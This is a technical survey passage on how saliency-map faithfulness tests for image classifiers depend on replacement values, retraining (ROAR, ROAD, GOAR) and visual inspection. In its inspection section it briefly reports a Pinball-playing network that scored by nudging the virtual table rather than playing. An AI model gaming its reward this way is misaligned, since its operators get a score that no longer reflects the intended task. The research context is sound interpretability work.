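- Attention masking leaves a patch out of the computation altogether, so it needs no substitute colour. It works only on transformers.

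Replacing a pixel with "zero" can mean different things in different papers. Researchers often rescale pixel values before giving them to a network so that the dataset average is 0. Gevaert and colleagues do this, so setting a pixel to 0 in their tests gives it the mean colour. Without rescaling, 0 usually means black. Anyone reporting a "zero" replacement should therefore also report the scale.

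### How the replacement value picks the winner in a linear model

The choice of replacement matters even for a simple model. Suppose the score is $s = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(0.1, 1.0)$, so $s = 1.3$. Feature 1 has the larger weight, but feature 2 has the larger value. The table shows how much the score changes when a tester alters one feature, averaged over any noise used.

| What the tester does to the feature | Change for feature 1 | Change for feature 2 | Larger change |
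|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | Feature 2 |
| Adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Feature 1 |
| Replaces it with uniform noise between 0 and 1 | +1.2 | −0.5 | Feature 1 |
| Sets it to −1 | −3.3 | −2.0 | Feature 1 |

Every row except the second follows from one formula. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $r_i$ is its replacement value (or the average replacement value, for noise), the score falls by

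$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

This is also the importance that Integrated Gradients gives the feature when its reference image is $r$. So on a linear model, no method can get a better deletion score than Integrated Gradients if the deletion test also uses $r$. When a test replaces removed features with black, Integrated Gradients with a black reference may come first only because the two settings match.

Picard and colleagues prove two propositions about linear models. The first states that when removed features are replaced with zero, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score. All four rank features by $w_i x_i$. RISE does so because its scores are half of $w_i x_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every feature. To compute the deletion score, Picard and colleagues add up the model's scores after each removal, and a lower total is better.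 In the example, the four methods remove feature 2 first, which gives 0.3 and then 0, a total of 0.3. Plain gradients rank by weight and so remove feature 1 first, which gives 1.0 and then 0, a total of 1.0.

According to the second proposition, plain gradients and SmoothGrad have the lowest deletion score when the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1. This is true of the size of the change, which is 1.5 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, but not of the deletion score as Picard and colleagues define it. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it raises the model's score wherever the weight is positive. Starting with feature 1 gives 2.8 and then 3.3, a total of 6.1, while starting with feature 2 gives 1.8 and then 3.3, a lower total of 5.1. The error is in the last step of the proof, which treats a sum as smallest when the largest weights get the largest multipliers, although that arrangement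 makes it largest.

The last row of the table shows that their broader conclusion doesn't depend on this proposition. Setting features to −1 lowers the score in both cases, so the sign isn't a problem. Removing feature 1 first now gives −2.0 and then −4.0, a total of −6.0, while removing feature 2 first gives −4.7. Plain gradients therefore do better than Gradient times Input on the same model and input. A value of −1 is ordinary, since black becomes negative once the pixels are rescaled to average 0. The lower the replacement value, the closer the order of the drops comes to the order of the weights.

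Each method gets the order right for one of the two replacement values. The deletion score doesn't indicate which value counts as removal, so the tester has to decide.

### How much rankings change on real classifiers

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs, varying only the replacement value. Their 11 options were zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the mean and median colours of the dataset, the mean colour of the picture, pixels shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area, and two ways of scrambling the picture's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much between options that, in their view, someone could pick a replacement value to favour a particular method.

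Insertion, which starts from a fully replaced picture and restores the original pixels, gave much more stable rankings over 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues don't find this stability reassuring. To judge how unfamiliar each altered picture was, they measured its distance to the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution pictures. Most of the deletion score came from pictures closer to the training data.

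They think this explains the stability. Every insertion test begins with a very strange picture, so maps score well if they make the picture look ordinary again in as few steps as possible, whatever the replacement value. If so, the rankings agree because they share a bias. When an input is far from the training data, training gives little reason to trust the output, but the distance doesn't prove that the output is arbitrary.

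Combining the two scores didn't solve the problem. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues found that subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area made rankings more consistent, and Møller and colleagues later used this combined score to evaluate Ra-NEM. But when Picard and colleagues repeated the calculation with 12 methods and 10 replacement values, the rankings still depended on which value was used. They attribute the difference in results to Blücher and colleagues' replacement values, none of which removed much information. On a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, deletion was again unstable and insertion was less stable than on ResNet50.

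Other studies have found more agreement. Gevaert and colleagues compared a constant colour, blur and noise on ImageNet, using 14 explanation methods. Deletion scores from the three replacements correlated at between 0.75 and 0.87. For insertion, constant and blur correlated at 0.89, but noise correlated at only 0.54 with constant and 0.60 with blur. They concluded that different versions of the same test mostly give redundant information.

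That need not contradict Picard and colleagues, who found deletion to be the unstable test, because Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlations across pictures and averaged them over the explanation methods. A high correlation means that the pictures on which Grad-CAM does well with blur tend to be those on which it does well with noise. Grad-CAM could still rank first among the methods with blur and fifth with noise. Their deletion test also replaced at most 15% of the pixels, which limits how much any replacement value can matter.

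*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compares replacements more closely, testing eight existing methods and two versions of its own on a vision transformer with 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.254 with black, 0.280 with the mean and 0.323 with blur, and the other methods' areas rose in the same way, probably because blur leaves more of the picture's information in place. The ranking of the ten methods stayed the same, except that two in the middle with very close scores swapped places between black and the other two replacements.

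So rankings don't always depend on the replacement value. Black, the mean and blur are all fairly smooth, whereas Picard and colleagues also used noise and shuffled pixels, which disturb a picture in quite different ways. The gaps between methods also matter, since a small shift can reverse a close result. Schinagl and colleagues still list sensitivity to the replacement value as a limitation of their work.

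### Removing information without making the picture strange

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove the information in a region and keep the picture close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the logits fell as the replacement covered more of the picture, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training picture. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also produced pictures further from the training data.

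This trade-off also affects inpainting, which makes the filled-in picture look natural but can restore the feature that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the well-known example of a classifier that recognises a husky or a wolf by the snow in the background. A faithful map highlights the snow, so the test removes the snow first. The inpainting model then fills the hole with more snow, because the rest of the picture shows a dog in a snowy landscape. The score stays high and the faithful map fails the test. If a map highlights the dog instead, the inpainting model may replace the dog with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier relies on.

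In another example, one map selected scattered random pixels and a second selected a more structured region. The inpainting model rebuilt much the same picture in both cases, so both maps would get about the same deletion score even though they selected different pixels.

Inpainting is still useful for testing whether a region adds anything that the rest of the picture doesn't already reveal. Snow that can be inferred from the surrounding snow adds little, so it can get a low score even if the classifier used it. That score would mislead anyone trying to find what is wrong with the classifier.

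Picard and colleagues propose making a separate replacement picture for each network. They search for a picture that brings the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. The logits then come almost entirely from fixed constants in that layer, whatever the picture shows. To keep the result fairly natural, they hold the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for the dataset, $r$, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns fall:

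$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into a picture, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer. To remove a pixel from a photograph, the tester replaces it with the pixel at the same position in the generated picture.

This replacement gave a better trade-off than the existing options. Picard and colleagues admit that the search may not find the best possible picture, because the problem has many local solutions. They also found that the generated pictures differ greatly between networks, and they say no single picture can be empty for every network. Tests on different networks would therefore use different replacement values. They consider current inpainting models too unreliable for generating replacements, but leave open whether better ones could eventually be used.

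The improvement is also partly a result of how the method is designed, because the search minimises the activations that feed the logits, and Picard and colleagues count low logits as successful removal. A picture that carries no information as a whole may still carry some when a tester pastes a piece of it into a photograph of a dog, where its edges and texture stand out. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting rankings are right. Showing that would require a network whose actual reasons for its decisions are known. Another response to the same problem is to retrain the network on pictures with features removed.

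### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer offers a more direct way to remove part of a picture. It divides the picture into square patches and represents each one as a token, which here is a list of numbers. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others as a weighted average, and the weights are called attention. If $e_{ij}$ is the network's raw score for how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, and $K$ is the set of patches the tester keeps, attention masking changes the weights to

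$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp e_{ij}}{\sum_{k \in K} \exp e_{ik}} \quad \text{for } j \in K, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The removed patches contribute nothing, and the weights of the others still add up to one. Jain and colleagues found that a closely related approach, dropping the tokens entirely, substantially reduced missingness bias. Some bias may remain if the transformer was trained only on complete pictures.

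Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing parts of breast MRI scans: attention masking, and replacement with black, white or the scan's own darkest value ("minimum intensity"). Their transformer classified each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing, and removed 5% of each scan per step in the order given by each map. The pixels were rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the values used for black (−10) and white (10) were more extreme than any in the test scans.

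The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better, for a random ranking and four kinds of map. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
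| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM's lead over random | 0.008 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.176 |

With black as the replacement, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by only 0.008, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. A tester who used only black would have concluded that none of these maps was clearly better than guessing. With attention masking, on the same network and with the same maps, Grad-CAM's lead was 0.176 and the intervals were far apart.

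Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor result with fixed colours to strong out-of-distribution effects. The scores with black fit this explanation, because they are all close to one third, the average that a three-class model would show if it gave the same output for every damaged scan. The cause is more likely that −10 lies far outside the range of real scans than darkness alone, since minimum intensity is also dark and still gave Grad-CAM a lead of 0.153.

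Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how the tester removes patches, but their deletion scores support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in every column, though the gap between them is too small to mean much, and Grad-SAM always beats HiResCAM. The removal method strongly affects whether the test can distinguish the maps from chance.

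They prefer attention masking because it separates the methods more clearly and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The second reason is stronger, because a test could separate methods clearly while measuring something other than faithfulness, as insertion may do on ImageNet. Attention masking can't be used on convolutional networks, which have no tokens to leave out.

The network was correct on only 57% of the test scans, although it recognised malignant cases better than the other two classes. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful to a model whether or not the model is any good. That is right as a definition, but a weak classifier is often less confident to begin with, so its score has less room to fall and differences between maps are harder to detect. Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of the methods might not carry over to stronger models.

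### Running the test with more than one replacement

Since no replacement value is neutral for every network, a tester should normally use several. They should be of different kinds, because black, the mean and blur may give similar results while noise gives different ones. A reasonable set for a convolutional network is the dataset mean, blur and noise, and for a transformer the tester can add attention masking. At least one replacement should differ from any reference image or replacement value used by the explanation methods, so that a method can't score well merely because its settings match the test.

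Each replacement needs its own random control. In the MRI study, the random ranking scored from 0.355 to 0.512 depending on the replacement, so scores from different replacements can't be compared directly. Grad-CAM's 0.336 with attention masking looks slightly worse than its 0.332 with white, but its lead over random was more than twice as large with masking. If even the best map can't beat random with a particular replacement, that replacement is probably too destructive to give useful results. The tester should still report the result, since omitting it would make the others look more consistent than they were.

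Gevaert and colleagues instead recommend deciding first which replacement makes most sense for the data and model, rather than running the full test with many. This saves a lot of computation and works well when there is an obvious choice, such as when all the pictures have the same plain background. When there isn't, they suggest a small pilot study. In their example, they ran every version of the test on 64 pictures and discarded the versions whose rankings of the methods varied too much from picture to picture. A pilot can find noisy tests with little computation, but a biased replacement can also give consistent rankings, so consistency isn't enough to justify using only one replacement.

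The rankings should appear side by side, with one column for each replacement. An average across replacements can hide a reversal, and it gives more weight to whichever replacement spreads the scores most widely. Schinagl and colleagues report averages over black, mean and blur in their main results, but they give the separate figures in an appendix, so readers can check that the order hardly changed. The tester can claim that one map beats another across the whole set if it wins with every replacement, but if it wins with blur and loses with noise, the claim should name the replacement.

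## Retraining the model after removal

A network can treat a replacement colour as blank only if it has learned to. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore trained new networks on pictures with pixels already removed, a test they called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The test requires a map for every picture in a dataset, so it evaluates an explanation method rather than a single map.

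### The procedure and the original results

The test has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and use the explanation method to make a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top $t$ percent of pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training pictures, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test pictures.
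5. Repeat the process for other values of $t$, and for pixels chosen at random.

If the method finds informative pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal, from 10% to 90%. They also ran the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and blanks the others. They trained five networks on each of the resulting 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700.

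ImageNet pictures contain a lot of redundant information. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of test pictures correctly, compared with 76.7% for intact pictures. A network that had not been retrained classified only 0.5% correctly. The remaining pixels held enough information for 63.5% accuracy, so most of this drop occurred because the network had not been trained on pictures with missing pixels.

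The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks after the removal of 90% of the pixels. Lower is better for a ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradients | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
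| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The three basic methods did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, but in their full results Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10% removal on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, which the table shows applied to plain gradients, clearly did best. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

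Part of the difference comes from how the rankings treat negative scores. Integrated Gradients ranks strongly negative pixels last, although in a Birdsnap image they may lie on the bird, as the strongly positive ones do. Networks reached 62.6% accuracy on Birdsnap using only the top 10% of pixels in this ranking and 60.3% using only the bottom 10%, compared with about 38% for a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking apparently carried information about the class. Squaring a map moves large negative scores to the top, and this alone made the basic methods slightly better than random.

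*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that signed rankings leave behind information that distorts ROAR, and that mixing signed and squared maps exaggerated how well the test tells methods apart. It also found that keep-and-retrain separated methods well under consistent settings, and so disputes Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that it separates them poorly.

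### Information in the data and use by the model

Retraining ensures that the altered pictures resemble the network's training data, but it produces a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reason that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

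A third possibility is that the original network relied on the removed pixels and the new one learned to use something else. If the tester removes the pixels highlighted by a faithful map of the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, the new network trains on pictures without snow and can learn to recognise the animals. If it does this well, accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because, in their view, it can only assess which features are informative in the data, whereas the methods they were evaluating try to show which features a particular model uses.

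A small experiment by Hooker and colleagues makes the distinction clear, though they use it to argue for retraining. They generated data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

Only four of the 16 features carry information about the label, because the label depends on whether $z$ is positive and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for the other 12. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ is noise shared by all 16. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly when the 12 uninformative features were removed first. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and informative ones began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a good score to the worst possible ranking.

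But the original model did use those 12 features. Least squares generally gives them non-zero weights because they help to estimate the shared noise and cancel it out of the other four. Removing them leaves some of the noise, so the original model gets worse, whereas a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The ranking was therefore a bad guide to where the label information was, but a much better one to what the original model depended on.

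Hooker and colleagues also warn against using ROAR on models that ignore some inputs. A decision stump, for example, uses only a single feature. If two features are interchangeable, a stump retrained without one can switch to the other, and a random ranking may then beat the correct one. Recomputing the maps after each retraining would solve this, but it required too much computation at their scale. They consider neural networks exempt because every input can contribute to the output. But a network may still rely on only some of the inputs it could use, as the wolf classifier relies on the snow instead of the animal.

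### When the blank area reveals the class

Retraining also lets the network learn from the blanks. Suppose that in a set of photographs on grass, cats always sit on the left and dogs on the right. A map correctly highlights the animal, and the tester blanks the half of the picture that contains it. Every cat picture now has a grey left half and every dog picture a grey right half. The remaining grass doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs, but the new network can learn that grey on the left means "cat" and reach 100% accuracy. That is the worst possible result for a map on ROAR, so randomly removing half the pixels would score at least as well, even though the map removed all the original evidence.

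Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate what the network can learn from the pixels from what it can learn from the mask, the record of which pixels were removed. They use mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If $x'$ is the altered picture, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, then

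$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is the total class information in the altered picture, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the mask, and the last is the part of that information that can't be recovered from the altered picture.

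With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the class carries one bit of information. In the example, the grass adds 0 bits and the mask adds 1. Nothing is subtracted because the grey area makes the mask fully visible, so the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$. If the tester filled the gap with grass so well that nobody could tell which half was missing, the total would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. The new network would then have to guess, and the map would correctly get a good score.

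Rong and colleagues found that this kind of leakage is large on real pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been replaced with a fixed colour, and it made almost no mistakes.

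Leakage can also make a test's results contradict each other when pixels are removed in different orders. It raises accuracy in both orders, but high accuracy counts against a map when the most important pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least important pixels are removed first. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, for example, came last of four related methods in one order and first in the other.

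### Hiding the mask with ROAD

Rong and colleagues therefore replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Some of a missing pixel's neighbours may be missing too, so the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise exact averages of neighbouring pixels. This makes the replaced pixels much harder to detect than pixels filled with a fixed colour.

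They compared how eight explanation methods ranked under different versions of the test. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy average |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
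| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings once the new replacement was in use, so Rong and colleagues dropped that step. They call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to test one explanation method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

ROAD solves much of the problem of contradictory orders, but its results conflict with the original ROAR experiment. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, ROAD's replacement method ranked SmoothGrad first and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad last. Leakage can't fully explain the conflict, because plain Integrated Gradients beat both SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on CIFAR-10 even when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels. The dataset and network also differed from those in the ROAR experiment.

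Replacing removed pixels with the average of their neighbours also restores some of the removed information. Directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so an isolated missing pixel is easy to reconstruct, while the middle of a large gap is not. If a map marks scattered pixels, removing them may therefore remove very little information.

Another way to prevent leakage is to train one network on images with random pixels removed and use it to evaluate every map. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposed such an evaluator, called EVAL-X, after finding that some explanation methods learn to encode the model's prediction in their choice of features. Random masks contain no information about the class, so using their shapes would not help the evaluator predict the class during training.

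This doesn't catch every fake explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes fake explanations of film reviews, made by choosing words associated with the model's predicted label, without any other access to the model. Ten-word explanations scored 83.7% on one EVAL-X measure, above the cut-off meant to expose encoding.

### Blurring a map improves its score

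*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced InputIBA, which did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. After its maps were smoothed, InputIBA did about as well as those two methods.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this systematically on CIFAR-10, a dataset of house numbers and a dataset of bird species. They altered finished maps in two ways: Gaussian filtering, which blurs the map, and max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest value nearby. They made 81 comparisons for each operation, covering the three datasets, nine kinds of map (including random and edge-detector maps) and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 comparisons and max-pooling in 74. For ROAD the figures were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask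 didn't remove the effect. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

Neither operation uses the network or the picture, so neither can add information about the network to the map. The data processing inequality states this formally. Let $X$ be the picture, $Z$ the facts about the network and explanation method that produced the map $A$, and $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map. Then

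$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

A better ROAR score after blurring therefore can't mean that the map has become more informative about the network. Song and colleagues give an example in which each image has two black-or-white pixels and the label is the color of the first. Suppose an explanation marks pixel 1 for half of the networks and pixel 2 for the others. Removing the marked pixel and retraining gives 50% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second, or 75% on average. Processing the maps so that they all mark pixel 1 lowers average accuracy to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, but the maps then contain no information about the network.

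The inequality proves only that a ROAR score doesn't measure a map's information about the network, not that a blurred map is less faithful. Negating every value in a map preserves all its information but reverses its ranking of the pixels. Processing can also improve a map's ranking while discarding information, as squaring may do.

Comparing two kinds of random mask, neither of which depends on a network, gives stronger evidence of a fault. On the bird dataset, Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With 10% of the image removed, accuracy after retraining was 75.6% for scattered pixels and 65.9% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% for scattered pixels and 5.3% for the rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, whereas scattered holes leave its outline visible.

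This casts doubt on the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Some of the two methods' advantage over removing scattered random pixels may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. A fairer control would use random masks that are as smooth as the methods' maps.

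Song and colleagues recommend reporting each method's total variation alongside its ROAR score. Total variation measures how much neighbouring values in a mask differ, so it is low for smooth masks. Differences in total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between unprocessed maps, depending on the dataset and the level of removal.

### Two proposed repairs

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two pictures from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One explanation gives the pixels scores of $(1, 2, 0)$, which match the difference, and another gives $(2, 1, 0)$. The pictures become indistinguishable only after ROAR removes both of the first two pixels, so both explanations get the same result.

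GOAR instead subtracts the map from the picture, at increasing strength. Subtracting the first explanation from the difference between the pictures leaves nothing, but subtracting the second leaves $-1$ and $1$, which a network could still use. The subtraction can also leave unnatural traces that reveal the class. To remove them, Park and colleagues add a little noise and pass the picture through a diffusion model, which turns noisy pictures into realistic ones. They then retrain the classifier and count the pictures it misclassifies. The count includes pictures misclassified at lower strengths, because subtracting too much can make the classes distinguishable again.

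GOAR's results correlated positively with answer keys from simple models, such as logistic regression, in all 18 combinations of three tabular datasets and six measures of agreement. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 1.00. ROAR's results correlated negatively in all 18. This is strong evidence against ROAR for such models, but weaker evidence about its performance on photographs. In a linear model the gradient equals the weights, so a test that moves inputs along the map is well suited to giving the right answer a high score.

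GOAR is also slow, and Park and colleagues admit that the diffusion model may miss broad, smooth traces. Without the diffusion step, every method did worse than random. They accept pixel removal when the aim is only to rank pixels, as it is for many saliency maps. Because GOAR retrains the classifier, it could still give a faithful map of the wolf classifier a poor score.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, avoided retraining and tried to average out the biases of individual tests. They ran ablation on 13 combinations of dataset and network, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, which gave 26 test cases. The rankings of eight explanation methods varied widely across these cases. The correlation between rankings exceeded 0.8 in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none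 of the nine between removal orders. Rankings stayed similar across the later stages of training a single network. Using ROAD on four of the cases still produced no correlation above 0.8.

Their summary score, Meta-Rank, depends on how often each method beats each of the others. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the cases, the scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

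Winning 20 of 26 cases, for example, corresponds to a gap of about 1.2. Gradient times Input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, while plain gradients scored −0.05. Combining many cases protects against choosing one that favours a particular method. Duan and colleagues hope that it also neutralises the bias from replacing pixels, but a bias that affects every case in the same direction would remain. Replacing pixels with zero may introduce such a bias, since Picard and colleagues' result for linear models suggests that it favours both of the top methods.

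### When retraining is worth the cost

Researchers still use ROAR as evidence of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the half of the pixels its method ranked highest reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 30%, lower than for any competing method. It concludes that its method best identifies the features essential to the model's decision. The result supports the narrower claim that the removed pixels contained a lot of class information that a new network couldn't find elsewhere. To judge even that claim, readers would need to know how smooth the masks were.

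Retraining takes so much computation that it limits how thoroughly researchers can run the test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each, and left out ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* proposes reducing the computation by fine-tuning the existing network, or only its final classification layer. Fine-tuning only that layer keeps most of the original network, though the layer can still learn to use different evidence.

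Retraining is most useful for questions about the data. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether chest X-rays would still support a diagnosis without the marker in the corner. It can blank the same corner in every scan, retrain the network and compare its accuracy with the original's. Since the blank is identical in every scan, its shape can't reveal the diagnosis. If accuracy falls sharply, the marker carried information that the new network couldn't get from the rest of the scan. If accuracy barely changes, the scans contain enough other evidence, but the original network may still have relied on the marker.

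## Inspecting saliency maps by eye

A hospital would blank the corner of every scan only if it already suspected that the corner affected the network's output. People often form such suspicions by looking at saliency maps, and some have turned out to be right. But a map can look just as convincing when it reflects almost nothing the network has learned, and closer inspection doesn't reveal the difference.

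### Faults that people found by looking

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that isn't a neural network. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses well, as did a neural network trained for the same task.

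They made maps for both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model one layer at a time. If unit $j$ holds a share $R_j$ of the output and input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to that unit, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The pixels' scores add up to the model's output. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector model they highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and researchers using the benchmark had overlooked it.

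Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to test whether the models relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" output considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". The maps had pointed to the tag, but the edits are stronger evidence that the Fisher vector model used it, because they would have had no effect if the model had ignored it.

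They also made maps for a neural network that played the video game Pinball. After long training, the maps no longer highlighted the flippers because, as the games showed, the network scored by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether people could spot a fault the researchers had deliberately created. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the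 classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group. Every student saw the photographs twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations. The students also never judged a good classifier, so it is unclear whether the explanations would have made them distrust one too.

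Inspection worked in these cases because the clue was visible, confined to one part of the picture and easy to name. The viewers also had some idea of what the model ought to use. A copyright tag stands out only to someone who knows it has nothing to do with horses. If a network relied on a picture's overall colour balance, a map would have no region to highlight.

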